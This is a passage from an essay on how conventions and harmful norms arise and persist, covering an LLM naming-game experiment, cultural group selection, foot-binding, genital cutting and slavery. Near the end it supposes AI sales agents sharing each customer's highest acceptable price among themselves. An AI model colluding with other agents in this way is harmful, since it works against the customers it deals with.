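Populations of language models also settle on conventions, and which one they settle on can depend on something other than payoffs. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had 24 copies of one model play a naming game. In each interaction, two randomly paired agents each chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw its last five interactions in its prompt but wasn't told that it belonged to a population.

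The experimenters tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Meta's Llama. Every population came to agree on a single letter, and all but those using the oldest model did so by the fifteenth round. Larger populations, of up to 200 agents, agreed about as quickly. The experimenters rewarded agreement only within pairs, not across the whole population.

All the letters were worth the same, so each should have won equally often, but some won much more often than others. With only the letters Q and M to choose from, agents of all four models showed no significant preference in their first move, so testing them one at a time, before they had any memory, would not have revealed the bias. Yet their populations favoured one of the two letters. Llama 3.1 populations favoured M because of how agents reacted to repeated failure. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against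 M chose M next 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, an agent chose Q only 45% of the time. By the third interaction, agents chose M about 56% of the time overall, and each further match on M reinforced that preference.

Flint Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the losing letter. Earlier experiments with people had found that about 25% of a group could overturn a convention in this way. Among the language models, the necessary share ranged from 2% (one agent in a population of 48) to 67%. It took more of these agents to overturn the favoured letter than the other one. Llama 3.1 populations that began with everyone using Q switched to M without any such agents. This resembles the transitions that Young described, but both letters carried the same reward, so the direction came from the model's tendencies rather than from the safety of either choice.

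Barrie and Törnberg objected that the models might have recognised the game from their training data and simply done what textbooks describe, and that agents who repeat a successful choice will trivially reach agreement. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answer in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that if every pair stuck to its first successful letter, different pairs would stick to different letters and the population would never agree. When they asked the models how many opponents they faced, the models always answered one. Knowledge of coordination games may well explain why agents repeat what works, but not why M beats Q or why a population that already agrees on Q would abandon it.

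The rules of the game imposed the −50 penalty for a mismatch, so these agents never had to decide whether to punish one another. No letter was better for the population than any other, so the experiment also doesn't show whether language models would get stuck hunting hare when they would all do better hunting stag.

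## How competition between groups selects norms

A group that hunts stag earns a third more than a group that hunts hare, but no hare hunter gains by switching alone. If the two groups compete, the better convention can still spread, because the hare hunters may lose land or members to the stag hunters, or may decide together to copy them.

In cultural group selection, socially learned traits spread because the groups that have them conquer other groups, grow faster, attract members or are imitated. In highland New Guinea, a clan that loses a war usually breaks up and its members join clans where they have relatives, so the clan's customs can disappear while most of its people survive. The Hutterites, a communal Christian sect in North America, have grown quickly because they have large families and few members leave. In laboratory games, people move from groups that cannot punish free riders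 to groups that can. British firms made the first synthetic dyes, but by 1900 German firms dominated the market with the help of their research laboratories, which British and American companies later imitated.

How a norm spreads between groups depends partly on whether outsiders can see it. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* gives the example of fishing crews, who can tell from a rival's antennas that its boats use radios. They cannot see a rival's bookkeeping, so a good bookkeeping system may spread only because crews without one go out of business.

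### Selection within and between groups

The Price equation, which separated selection from redesign, can also separate competition between groups from competition inside them. Let $p_g$ be the share of cooperators in group $g$, $f_g$ the group's average fitness and $f_{\text{mean}}$ the average over everyone. If the groups start out equal in size, the overall share of cooperators changes by

$$\Delta p_{\text{mean}} = \operatorname{Cov}\!\left(\frac{f_g}{f_{\text{mean}}},\, p_g\right) + \text{mean of } \left(\frac{f_g}{f_{\text{mean}}}\,\Delta p_g\right)$$

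The first term is positive if groups with more cooperators grow faster, and the second is the weighted change inside groups.

Suppose two groups each contain 100 AI agents, and cooperators spend time warning the rest of their group about fraudulent customers. An agent's fitness is 1 plus the share of cooperators in its group, and cooperators lose 0.1 for the time this takes.

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
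|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperators at the start** | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| **Fitness of a cooperator** | 1.7 | 1.1 | |
| **Fitness of a defector** | 1.8 | 1.2 | |
| **Cooperators one generation later** | 136 of 172 (79.1%) | 22 of 118 (18.6%) | 158 of 290 (54.5%) |

The share of cooperators falls within both groups, but their overall share rises because most of them are in the group that grows faster. The first term of the equation adds 5.6 percentage points and the second subtracts 1.1. If both groups had started with 50% cooperators, they would have grown equally fast, the first term would have been zero, and the overall share of cooperators would have fallen to 48.3%.

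The equation also gives the minimum difference between groups. Let $b$ be the gain in everyone's fitness when a group goes from no cooperators to all cooperators, which here is 1, and let $c$ be the 0.1 that a cooperator gives up. If $V$ is the total variance in whether agents cooperate and $V_b$ is the part that lies between groups, the first term equals $(b-c)V_b$ and the second equals $-c(V-V_b)$, both divided by average fitness. Their sum is positive when

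$$F_{ST}\, b > c, \qquad F_{ST} = \frac{V_b}{V}$$

$F_{ST}$ is 0 if the groups are alike and 1 if all the variation lies between them. In the example it is 0.36, well above the 0.1 needed for cooperation to spread. A split of 66% and 34% cooperators would be just enough for cooperation to spread, but at 65% and 35% it would decline.

This advantage doesn't last if the two groups keep growing side by side. Cooperators reach about 69% of the total after seven generations. By then nearly everyone belongs to group A, so little competition between groups remains. Defectors keep gaining inside A, and after 23 generations cooperators are a minority again. For cooperators to stay in the majority, something has to keep the groups different or stop defectors from gaining inside them.

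Punishment can make many different norms stable, so groups can keep different norms. *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* (Handley and Mathew, 2020) describes two populations of herders. One forbids stealing livestock from anyone who follows the same rule, and the other forbids it only when the victim is a relative. A herder in the second population cannot adopt the better rule alone, because he or she would be punished for breaking the local norm. The populations therefore stay different while the first one prospers.

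Smith (2020), in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, points out that researchers use "cultural group selection" to mean several different processes. In one, people conform even to norms that are bad for them personally. In another, punishment makes compliance worthwhile, and competition between groups then selects among norms that are already stable. A third involves institutions that groups maintain only because rivals would otherwise defeat them. Similarly, an AI company that tested its systems carefully only to stay ahead of rivals might stop once it had none.

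### How much groups differ

Human groups rarely differ enough genetically to meet the condition, because migration mixes their genes. Handley and Mathew cite a study of 27 neighbouring ethnic groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in which the largest genetic $F_{ST}$ was 0.002. At that value, a gene for helping would have to benefit the group 500 times as much as it harmed the helper.

Migrants bring their genes with them but may adopt local customs, so cultural differences between groups can survive much more mixing than genetic differences can. Bell, Richerson and McElreath (2009) compared genetic data with answers to the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their beliefs and attitudes. Between neighbouring countries, cultural $F_{ST}$ was about ten times genetic $F_{ST}$. Handley and Mathew found cultural $F_{ST}$ values of 0.087 to 0.215 between ethnic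 groups in Kenya. At an $F_{ST}$ of 0.1, a norm's benefit to the group needs to be only ten times the loss to those who follow it.

These figures show that culture gives group selection more variation to act on, but they average over many beliefs, some of which may not affect a group's success. They also measure what people say, which may differ from what they do. Smith describes the Mukogodo of Kenya, who say they prefer sons but invest more in their daughters. They probably borrowed the stated preference from higher-status neighbours.

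### How fast groups replace one another

Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995) used ethnographers' records from New Guinea to estimate how often groups disappear. Among the Mae Enga, 18% of clans went extinct in a 25-year generation. Across the ethnic groups in the study, the figure ranged from 1.6% to 31.3%, with a median of 16.7%. They calculated that at such rates, a norm that helped groups would take 500 to 1,000 years to spread to most of them.

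That is fast enough to help explain the growth of states over several thousand years, but too slow to explain changes in cooperation within a lifetime. Migration and imitation can work faster. Among AI companies, the speed would depend on how often companies fail or copy one another. Replacing a company's model every few months wouldn't speed up this process unless its norms changed too.

In *The New Guinea Puzzle*, the social scientist Peter Turchin argues that these extinction rates apply to groups that are too small. Clans that fight each other usually belong to the same people and share most of their culture, so the culture changes little when one clan replaces another. New Guinea has more than 1,000 languages, which suggests that whole cultures rarely eliminate one another there. Turchin attributes this to mountains and forest, which keep wars small. On the open Eurasian steppe, by contrast,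 a few peoples spread their languages over thousands of kilometres.

Thomas Currie, Turchin and colleagues (2020) tested this idea on 3,000 years of history in Africa, Europe and Asia. They found that large societies were more common where people had farmed for longer and where the steppe was closer, but found no such link with how productive the land could be. They used nearness to the steppe as an indirect measure of the intensity of warfare, because horsemen from the steppe threatened the farming societies around it. But trade and new techniques also travelled along the steppe. Even if war did produce large states, it selected for whatever held them together, which could be fair courts or forced labour.

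### Whom people think they should help

If competition between cultural groups shaped norms, people should feel more obliged to help strangers from similar groups than from dissimilar ones. Handley and Mathew tested this among the Turkana, Samburu, Rendille and Borana, four herding peoples of northern Kenya who compete for pasture and water. They asked 759 people from nine clans whether they agreed with 49 norms, and used the answers to calculate how much norms differed between groups ($F_{ST}$).

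Nearly all of them also judged 16 short stories in which someone could help or harm a stranger, for instance by sharing a well or stealing livestock. For some participants the stranger came from the main character's clan, and for others from a different clan or ethnic group. The less similar the two groups were, the less often people approved of cooperating. In the statistical model, raising $F_{ST}$ from 0.05 to 0.15 nearly halved the probability of approval, while geographic distance had no significant effect. Differences in norms about raiding predicted cooperation best.

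The result fits the theory, but the effects of cultural difference and distance are hard to separate because the two were so closely correlated (0.93). Handley and Mathew reply that raiding norms were less closely correlated with distance (0.63) and still had the strongest effect, so they argue that familiarity alone cannot explain the pattern. The study also measured approval rather than behaviour, and it compared only four ethnic groups.

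In one exception, Rendille participants approved of helping the Samburu more often than of helping another Rendille clan, although they were culturally closer to the other clan. The Rendille are few and militarily weak, and they depend on good relations with the Samburu. Handley and Mathew suggest that elders may have worked out this norm by deliberation, which would make it more like a company policy than the result of generations of selection.

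### Competition between firms

Firms resemble AI companies more closely than clans do. Francois, Fujiwara and van Ypersele (2018), in *The origins of human prosociality*, found that people became more trusting when competition increased in their state or when they moved to a more competitive industry. Their explanation is that firms whose employees cooperate well outcompete those whose employees don't, so people in competitive industries get used to cooperation and come to expect it of others.

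The measure of trust was a survey question about whether most people can be trusted or one can't be too careful. In *Doux Commerces*, an earlier working paper, van Ypersele and Francois calculated that workers in an industry one standard deviation more competitive than another were about 5% more likely to give a trusting answer. People who already trust others might choose such industries, so *Competition Builds Trust* (Francois, Fujiwara and van Ypersele, 2011) studied a change that workers had not chosen. American states deregulated their banks at different times, which made it easier for new firms to get loans and compete, and trust rose after competition increased. This is better evidence of cause and effect than the comparison between industries.

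They also ran a laboratory game, described in the university press release *Outside competition breeds more trust among coworkers* (2018). Strangers met in pairs, and each had 10 euros to keep or put into a common pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.5 and split it equally, so each euro a player contributed returned only 75 cents to that player. As usual in such games, contributions fell from round to round. In a second version, a pair received its pool only if it had contributed at least as much as another, randomly chosen pair. Contributions were higher in every round and didn't decline, and players reported more trust afterwards.

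But the second version also changed what was in each player's interest. If everyone contributes all 10 euros, each player receives 15, and a player who keeps the money instead ends up with only 10 because the pair loses its pool. Contributing everything is now a Nash equilibrium, and so is contributing nothing. Competition turned a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, so players could have cooperated out of self-interest. The experiment shows that people respond to competition between groups, but no group died out or was imitated. *Group-Level Selection Increases Cooperation in the Public Goods Game* comes closer to selection because its lowest-earning groups went extinct. Contributions in that experiment became very high.

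These results are only partly encouraging for AI. An AI company under pressure may need its agents to share information and check each other's work, but none of these findings concerns how a firm's employees treat its customers or rivals.

### What the critics say

The psychologist Steven Pinker (2012), in *The False Allure of Group Selection*, objected to calling such cases natural selection. Natural selection explains how blind variation can produce things that look designed, but leaders often design a society's institutions on purpose, and empires don't clearly reproduce. Pinker also argued that groups can get people to fight for them by force or reward, so successful armies aren't evidence that people evolved to sacrifice themselves.

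These are good objections to using group selection to explain human nature. They matter less for explaining which norms spread, because the Price equation works the same way whether a norm began by accident or by design. Deliberate design does mean, though, that a group can improve without competition. Smith describes the Turkish fishing village of Alanya, where overfishing had become a serious problem by the 1970s. After ten years of trial and error, and without needing to defeat or copy another village, the villagers settled on a system for sharing fishing rights that benefited everyone and made cheating easy to detect.

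Biologists who use inclusive fitness, which counts the effects of an act on relatives as well as on the actor, also object that group selection is a second way of doing the same calculation. The condition $F_{ST}\,b > c$ has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with $F_{ST}$ in place of relatedness. They add that calling the results of group selection altruism can be misleading. In a group of 100, an agent that starts warning others about fraud gives up 0.1 and gets back only 0.01, because it raises the share of cooperators by one hundredth. In a group of five it gets back 0.2, so it gains by cooperating even though the defectors around it gain more. Someone who compares agents only within the group would call both cases altruism, but the second is self-interest. Smith reports that experts disagree about whether the two methods always give the same answer.

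Evidence about how people learn is the most serious problem for some versions of the theory. According to Smith, experiments find little conformity in situations that require cooperation. People more often copy the highest earner, who within a group is usually selfish. *Why humans might help strangers* adds that conformity makes helping harder to evolve in some mathematical models. Smith also cites a survey of 60 societies, all of which considered it good to help relatives, help the group, return favours and be brave. This agreement is surprising if punishment can make any norm last, though Smith allows that groups with worse norms may already have disappeared.

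Fieldwork has not always supported the theory either. *Testing the cultural group selection hypothesis in Northern Ghana and Oaxaca* (2016) reports that in two regions with many ethnic groups, the cultural group did not appear to be the unit that was evolving, and selection had not made culture more uniform. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* (2021) raises a theoretical objection, that a "cancellation effect" makes it harder for costly cooperation to evolve. If groups compete mainly with their neighbours and neighbours tend to be alike, cooperative groups often compete with other cooperative groups, so cooperation gives them less of an advantage.

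Competition between groups therefore seems to be one of several influences on which norms spread. The evidence is strongest for the claim that better-organised groups displace worse-organised ones or attract their members. It is much weaker for the claim that this competition made people willing to sacrifice their own interests.

### What would count as a group of AI systems

A group in this sense shares a norm and can do better or worse than other groups because of it. The copies of a model do not form a group if they work for competing owners and have no common rules. At least three kinds of AI group could qualify.

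| | What keeps agents to the norm | How a successful norm spreads |
|---|---|---|
| **A company's fleet** | Shared prompts, permissions and updates | The company grows, or rivals copy its settings |
| **Agents using a shared protocol** | Members refuse to deal with agents that break its rules | Operators join the protocol that works best |
| **AI systems under one state** | Laws, inspections and government contracts | The state grows, conquers others or finds imitators |

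A company's fleet can be far more uniform than any human group. If one company sets all its agents to cooperate and another sets none to, $F_{ST}$ is 1 and cooperators lose nothing within their fleet because it contains no defectors. Cooperation then spreads whenever $b$ exceeds $c$. Rewriting one agent's prompt so that it defects can end this advantage if other agents copy the prompt.

Differences between fleets are harder to maintain. Suppose the two groups in the earlier example each replace 30% of their agents every year with copies of the same outside model, half of which cooperate. Without selection, $F_{ST}$ falls from 0.36 to 0.18 after one year and to 0.09 after two, which is too low for cooperation to spread. If every company used that model for all its agents and configured them in the same way, $F_{ST}$ would be zero. Competition between those companies could then no longer select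 for or against the model's values, however widespread they were.

Companies could also develop similar norms without copying each other. In the naming game, separate populations of the same model often settled on the same letter. If models have similar tendencies in more important situations, fleets that never communicate may still develop the same conventions.

However, copying a model does not copy everything about the company that runs it. Two companies with identical weights can give their agents different instructions and permissions, reward staff for different results, and respond differently when an agent reports a problem. Some of this depends on unwritten know-how that rivals find hard to imitate, as with the German dye laboratories. Such differences could persist for years, but they are part of the company's value system, which cannot be determined from the weights alone.

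Even where AI companies stay different, there are too few of them for competition to separate useful norms from norms that spread only because the companies holding them had cheaper chips. There may be more contests between protocols and between small groups of agents, because people can start and abandon these much more easily than they can replace a leading AI company.

### Norms that help the group at others' expense

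The Price equation leaves out effects on anyone outside the competing groups. If one group gains 30 cattle in a raid and its neighbour loses 50, the raiders are better off but the region is poorer. In one Turkana area, cattle raiding accounts for half of all deaths among adult men. Turkana norms still encourage raids on other peoples but forbid raids on fellow Turkana, who number nearly a million.

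Handley and Mathew take this as evidence for cultural group selection, because herders know how raiding harms them and would presumably have changed the norm if they designed norms for their own benefit. But if one group stopped raiding on its own, its neighbours would still raid it. The groups are in a prisoner's dilemma, so raiding could persist even if both had designed their norms carefully. The elders who try to negotiate peace treaties between the groups have to solve the same problem.

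Cultural difference does not always lead to hostility. *The Evolutionary-Ecological Basis of Xenophilia* notes that neighbouring groups of bonobos can have different hunting traditions and still tolerate each other. The Kenyan herders were most willing to help strangers from other groups when the stranger was a hungry woman or an injured man on the way to hospital. Handley and Mathew suggest that the herders may have felt sympathy, or that the norms of helping such strangers came from the Kenyan state, which includes all four peoples.

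A company's fleet of AI sales agents could develop something like the herders' norms. The agents might warn each other about fraud and share the highest price each customer will pay. Both habits raise the company's profits, and rivals imitating the company could copy both. A marketplace that banned the sharing of customers' price limits might attract buyers from other marketplaces and grow, but only if buyers could tell that it enforced the ban. Competition between marketplaces would then favour a norm that competition between sales fleets had discouraged. Whether humans remain outsiders to such groups depends partly on whether they can choose which groups to deal with.

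## Stable norms that do harm

Cattle raiding lasts because it strengthens the groups that practise it, but other harmful norms have lasted for centuries while weakening nearly everyone who followed them. How a harmful norm fares in competition depends on what keeps it going.

| Type of norm | What keeps it going | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Coordination trap** | Anyone who stops alone loses partners | Nearly everyone who follows it |
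| **False enforcement** | People punish dissent to hide their own | Nearly everyone, including the enforcers |
| **Punishment of the generous** | Revenge, rivalry or suspicion | Generous people, then the whole group |
| **Domination** | Those who profit can block change | The people they control |
| **Harm to outsiders** | The group gains from what it does to others | People outside the group |

A norm can belong to more than one type, or move from one to another over time.

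### Foot-binding and the marriage market

For about a thousand years, mothers in China bound their daughters' feet, starting when the girls were six to eight. They bent the four smaller toes under the foot, forced the sole towards the heel and kept the foot in a tight bandage until it became a point about four inches long. The first six to ten years were extremely painful, perhaps one girl in ten died, and most of the survivors could barely leave the house.

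Mackie (1996), in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, argues that footbinding began as a way for emperors and other rich men to keep their many wives and concubines from other men. Families who hoped to marry their daughters to such men copied it, poorer families copied them, and eventually men with only one wife expected it too. By then its original purpose no longer mattered. Parents bound their daughters' feet because they thought nobody would marry the girls otherwise.

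A simple model shows why no family would stop foot-binding alone. *Female genital cutting without a cutting norm*, the preprint of a 2015 *Science* paper by Efferson, Vogt and colleagues, sets out the model for genital cutting, but it also fits foot-binding. Suppose a marriage is worth 10 to each family, binding does 2 worth of harm to a family, and marriages succeed only between families with the same custom. If a fraction $x$ of families bind, a binding family can expect $10x - 2$ and a non-binding family $10(1-x)$, so a family does better by binding whenever more than 60% of families do it. When everyone binds, each family gets 8. A family that stops alone gets 0, although each would get 10 if they all stopped together.

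This would explain why imperial bans in 1665 and 1847 failed while a different method succeeded. In 1874 missionaries founded a society whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The promise about sons meant that the daughters would have husbands. If members' children mostly married one another, the society could also work with far fewer than 40% of all families. A later society had 300,000 members. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural district south of Beijing, the share of bound feet fell from 99% in 1889 to 94% in 1899 and zero in 1919. (These figures presumably describe girls who had recently reached the age for binding, since older women's feet would not have recovered.)

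We would expect a convention to end this suddenly. The suddenness doesn't show how much the pledges contributed, because the campaign coincided with a revolution, a new ban in 1912 and growing foreign disapproval. But Mackie later learned that villages in Senegal had invented the same kind of pledge against female genital cutting without knowing of the theory, and that it was spreading to their neighbours.

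### Female genital cutting in Sudan

Mackie had predicted that pledges would work against cutting because it too was a condition of marriage. Development agencies came to spend millions of dollars a year on programmes based on this idea, and Efferson and colleagues tested it in 45 communities in the Sudanese state of Gezira. If families were coordinating, nearly all of those in a community would be expected to cut their daughters, or nearly none.

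Parents may not answer honestly about cutting, so the researchers looked for physical evidence. Families in Gezira almost always put henna on a girl's feet when she is cut, and at no other time in her early childhood, and traces stay on her toenails for weeks. In 2013 photographers took pictures of the feet of about 2,300 girls entering primary school, and doctors asked each girl whether she had been "purified", the local term. Only one community had a cutting rate of 100%. Rates in the others were spread smoothly between the extremes, with no gap between communities that cut and communities that didn't.

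A community might still contain two groups that marry only among themselves. To check, the researchers asked 2,458 adults whether their families would refuse a marriage because of the other family's practice. In every community, some said yes and others said no. They also gave 2,260 adults a test of unconscious associations with cut and uncut girls, and the scores formed one broad range instead of two groups.

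These results rule out the simplest trap, in which every family would stop cutting if the others did, but not a weaker one, in which only some families follow their neighbours. If some of the other families would always cut and the rest never would, a community could settle at a mixed rate. Efferson and colleagues accept that coordination matters to some families. But parents who cut for religious reasons, or because they think it makes a girl feminine, may continue whatever their neighbours announce. The University of Zurich warned that public declarations may only bring together families who were already inclined to stop.

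The same doubt applies to foot-binding. In 1835 between 50% and 80% of Chinese women had bound feet, depending on the place, so here too some families followed the norm and others did not. Class may explain the difference, since the poorest families needed women to work in the fields and often left their feet unbound.

### Enforcing a norm one dislikes

People also enforce norms they privately oppose. Centola, Willer and Macy (2005), in *The Emperor's Dilemma*, cite research on American students who were less comfortable with heavy drinking than they thought other students were. Someone who goes along with such a norm may worry about seeming insincere, and criticising people who don't comply is an easy way to look like a true believer.

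Their model has 1,000 agents on a grid, each of whom sees eight neighbours. Five are true believers, who always comply and who pressure others when they see too little compliance. The other 995 oppose the norm with a strength $S$ that varies between 0 and 0.38. Let $P$ be the share of an agent's neighbours who press for compliance minus the share who press against it. An opponent then behaves as follows:

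$$\text{complies if } P > S, \qquad \text{enforces if } P > S + 0.125$$

The 0.125 represents the extra burden of enforcing. If three of an opponent's eight neighbours are believers, $P$ is 0.375, which is high enough that about two thirds of opponents enforce the norm. Their enforcement puts pressure on agents further away, some of whom also begin to enforce, until nearly everyone is enforcing a norm that 99.5% of them dislike. The believers can then stop enforcing it, because others are.

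The cascade begins only if the believers live close together. If every agent can see the whole population, five believers among 1,000 put almost no pressure on anyone, and about a third of the population must be believers for a cascade to begin. Replacing more than a tenth of the links between neighbours with random links also prevents the cascade, because agents then see a more representative sample. But once everyone is enforcing the norm, nobody gains by stopping alone, even if everyone can see everyone else.

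Enforcement can end when the enforcers become sincere believers. In another version of the model, agents who have enforced the norm for long enough start to believe in it. They then have nothing to prove, so they stop pressuring others, and in a typical run two thirds of the population soon refuses to comply.

All this shows how an unpopular norm could spread, but it doesn't show how often that happens. Centola and colleagues concede that it may be nearly impossible to find convincing evidence that real enforcers are only pretending to believe in the norm.

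### Punishing people who give more

People usually punish those who contribute too little, but they can also punish those who contribute most. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008), 1,120 students in 16 cities played a game in groups of four. In each of ten rounds, every player had 20 tokens to keep or put into a common project. Each token in the project earned 0.4 tokens for each of the four players, so the giver lost 0.6 while the group as a whole gained 0.6. The students also played ten rounds in which they could spend a token to reduce another player's total by three.

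In every city, students punished players who had contributed less than they had. In some cities, they were almost as harsh toward players who had contributed as much or more. The table shows average contributions in six of the cities, starting with the one where students punished these equal or higher contributors least.

| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| **Boston** | 9.3 | 18.0 |
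| **Melbourne** | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| **Seoul** | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| **Samara** | 9.7 | 11.7 |
| **Athens** | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| **Muscat** | 10.0 | 9.9 |

Across the 16 cities, students gave less where they punished generosity more (a rank correlation of −0.90). In five cities, the chance to punish did not significantly raise contributions.

One explanation is revenge. Players did not know who had punished them, but they could guess that it was someone who had given more. With all the cities pooled, students who had just lost tokens were more likely to punish generous players. But in the eight cities where such punishment was most common, the link was statistically significant only in Samara and Seoul. Herrmann and colleagues suggest other motives, including rivalry, suspicion of people who seem too generous and resentment at being made to look bad. Students punished generosity more in countries where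 the rule of law was weak and where people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging. Each sample came from students in one city, so the results are weak evidence about whole nations.

### Slavery and its abolition

The norms described so far harmed nearly everyone, but slavery made slave owners rich. Belloc and Bowles (2013), in *The Persistence of Inferior Cultural-Institutional Conventions*, give two reasons a bad institution can last. If a few people hold most of the power, they can keep an institution that reduces total wealth but gives them a larger share of it. They may even block a reform that would make everyone richer, because nobody can guarantee that they would keep their share afterwards. If nobody has that much power, the institution may still last because each person does best by conforming. Belloc and Bowles model only the second case, but slavery depended heavily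 on power.

In 1944 the historian Eric Williams argued that Britain gave up slavery because its Caribbean colonies had become less profitable. Research in the 1970s showed that they were still lucrative. When Parliament abolished slavery in 1833, the government paid slave owners £20 million, 40% of the Treasury's annual spending. Suppressing the slave trade cost Britain nearly 2% of its national income each year from 1807 to 1867.

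In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill concludes that abolition was contingent, and that legal slavery might still be widespread if history had gone differently. One of the main reasons for this view, according to a podcast from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, is that slavery was fundamental to many civilisations but a lasting campaign to ban it began only once.

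The historian Christopher Leslie Brown, on whom MacAskill relies heavily, agrees with part of this. In the interview *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown says that slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century and that no country abolished it without Britain's example or pressure, but he does not go as far as calling the outcome highly contingent. Wyman-McCarthy (2023), in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*, points out that Brown stresses the historical moment, because the American Revolution had turned slavery into a political issue, while MacAskill stresses what activists chose to do. Schliesser (2022), in *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, objects that MacAskill credits moral persuasion and neglects revolution, war and the payments to slave owners.

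A single case can't show how likely abolition was. Because Britain pressured other countries, nobody can observe what they would have done on their own. The evidence better supports the narrower conclusion that economic competition did not end slavery by making it unprofitable. Britain gave up a profitable institution and then used its navy, treaties and bribes to make others do the same.

### What competition between groups removes and rewards

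Slavery also depended on whom people counted as outsiders, and a rule could protect insiders while the harm moved elsewhere. Slavery had died out within England and France by the end of the twelfth century, but both countries later enslaved Africans overseas on a vast scale. Wyman-McCarthy explains that Europeans of the time thought of the colonies as "beyond the line", where moral standards were looser. Mackie describes a similar pattern in Africa, where Islam forbade enslaving Muslims, so slave raiders travelled further as nearby peoples converted.

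Competition between groups works against norms that make a group poorer. At each city's average contribution, a player would have earned about 31 tokens a round in Boston and about 23 in Athens, before anyone paid for punishment. If such groups competed for members, those that punished generosity should shrink. A group caught in a coordination trap or a cascade of false enforcement is at a similar disadvantage if its rivals have avoided the same problem.

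But a norm can survive the defeat of the people who follow it. The Manchu, who conquered China in the seventeenth century, opposed foot-binding, but their subjects continued it for another 250 years because parents still wanted daughters-in-law with bound feet.

How domination affects a country's ability to compete depends largely on how its rulers use what they take. Spending it on weapons may help the country win, while spending it on palaces may cause it to fall behind. MacAskill notes that forced labourers made up about a quarter of Nazi Germany's workforce at their peak, while the regime was fighting a war for its survival.

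A norm of harming outsiders, such as cattle raiding, has none of these disadvantages if the victims cannot retaliate, because their losses only weaken a rival. More intense competition may therefore favor the norm more. The victims' losses put it at a disadvantage only if the two groups are linked, for example by a treaty, a shared government or trade that the raiders would lose.

### Hidden benefits and slow decline

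Even if a norm can last for centuries only by doing some good that outsiders overlook, the benefit may go to people other than those it harms. People claimed that foot-binding improved health and fertility, kept wives faithful and distinguished the Chinese from invaders. The medical claims were false. Some scholars link the custom to the growth of textile production. A girl who could not walk far may well have spent more time spinning, which might have benefited her family at her expense.

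The way foot-binding ended is some evidence against a large benefit of this kind. A family that profited from its daughter's spinning would have kept profiting after its neighbours stopped binding, yet in Tinghsien the practice disappeared completely. But the benefit might have vanished at about the same time, for example because factories undercut home spinning. To tell these explanations apart, historians would need records of girls' work from districts where binding ended at different dates.

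A norm can benefit those who conform without benefiting the group. In a 2013 analysis of 13 African countries, Wagner found that women who had undergone genital cutting were 40% more likely to marry. If cutting causes this difference, it may only affect which women marry, not how many. The harm is easier to measure. Efferson and colleagues cite an estimate that the girls who are 15 in a single year across six African countries will together lose nearly 130,000 years of life to complications in pregnancy and childbirth caused by cutting.

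People who follow such a custom may be unable to find out whether it helps. Mackie reports that some groups in Nigeria believe a baby will die if its head touches the clitoris during birth. He calls this a belief trap, because no mother would risk her child to test it. In the model of false enforcement, the norm spreads even though it has no hidden benefit. Slavery and raiding had visible benefits, but these went to the people doing the harm.

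A different objection is that bad norms die out by themselves if people wait long enough. Belloc and Bowles show why the wait may be very long. In their model, employers choose a contract and workers choose how to behave towards them. Suppose each side of a pair earns 1 if both are hostile, a little over 2 if both cooperate, and nothing if they don't match. If everyone starts out hostile, about a third of one class must try cooperation in the same round before the other class gains by switching. The chance that any one person deviates is

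$$\sigma = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta \Delta}}$$

where $\Delta$ is what the person loses by deviating and $\beta$ measures how reliably people choose what pays best. The table gives the average wait for enough deviations.

| People in each class | Chance of deviating | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| **12** | 5% | 220 rounds |
| **12, with $\beta$ twice as high** | 0.28% | 18 million rounds |
| **60** | 5% | 90 billion rounds |
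| **60, acting in teams of five** | 5% per team | 220 rounds |

Unlike the stag hunt, this model favours the better convention, but large groups of reliable decision-makers may take too long to adopt it for that to matter. Acting in teams shortens the wait because 60 people in teams of five make only 12 independent decisions. Pledge societies go further and arrange the change deliberately.

A harmful norm may also change without disappearing. *A Stepping Stone Approach to Understanding Harmful Norms* describes a shift in Somalia from a very severe form of genital cutting to a milder one. The milder form could be a step towards giving up the practice, or it could become the new norm.

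### Which of these norms AI agents could reproduce

This evidence comes from people and simple simulations, so applying it to AI is partly guesswork. Three differences seem especially relevant: AI agents may be able to see one another's values, developers can update the agents quickly, and many agents share the same training.

False enforcement should be rare among agents that can see one another's values, because pretending would be pointless. Seeing only behaviour would help less. A public record of who enforces what would stop five believers from misleading 1,000 agents, but once most agents were enforcing a norm, the record would make it look popular. Shared training could make the outcome more extreme by giving agents similar values of $S$. In the model, three enforcing neighbours are enough to recruit every agent if all agents have an $S$ of 0.2, but none if all have an $S$ of 0.3.

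Agents could easily fall into coordination traps over contract terms or useless certificates, and agents that rarely make mistakes could stay in them longer than people would. But if a few companies noticed such a trap and wanted to end it, they could update their agents together and end it faster than any society whose members pledge to abandon a custom.

Agents are more likely to punish generous agents if developers select them by rank. An agent that spends one token to make a rival lose three becomes poorer but gains on that rival. If developers rewarded total earnings instead, the same act would count against the agent. In a fleet that shares its profits, it would also lower the owner's earnings.

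Knowing another party's values offers little protection against domination, since enslaved people usually knew what their owners wanted. The risk of domination depends on who controls access to computing power, updates and marketplaces. Fast updating could strengthen whoever has that control, because they could change the rules before others had time to organise.

Norms that harm outsiders seem the easiest for AI populations to reproduce. Agents that could see each other's values would more easily recognise their own group, shared training would make its members alike, and fast updates would spread any profitable practice among them. Sales agents that tell each other the highest price each customer will pay would fit this pattern, unless customers could detect the practice and buy elsewhere.

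## Whether AI that serves humans can hold its place

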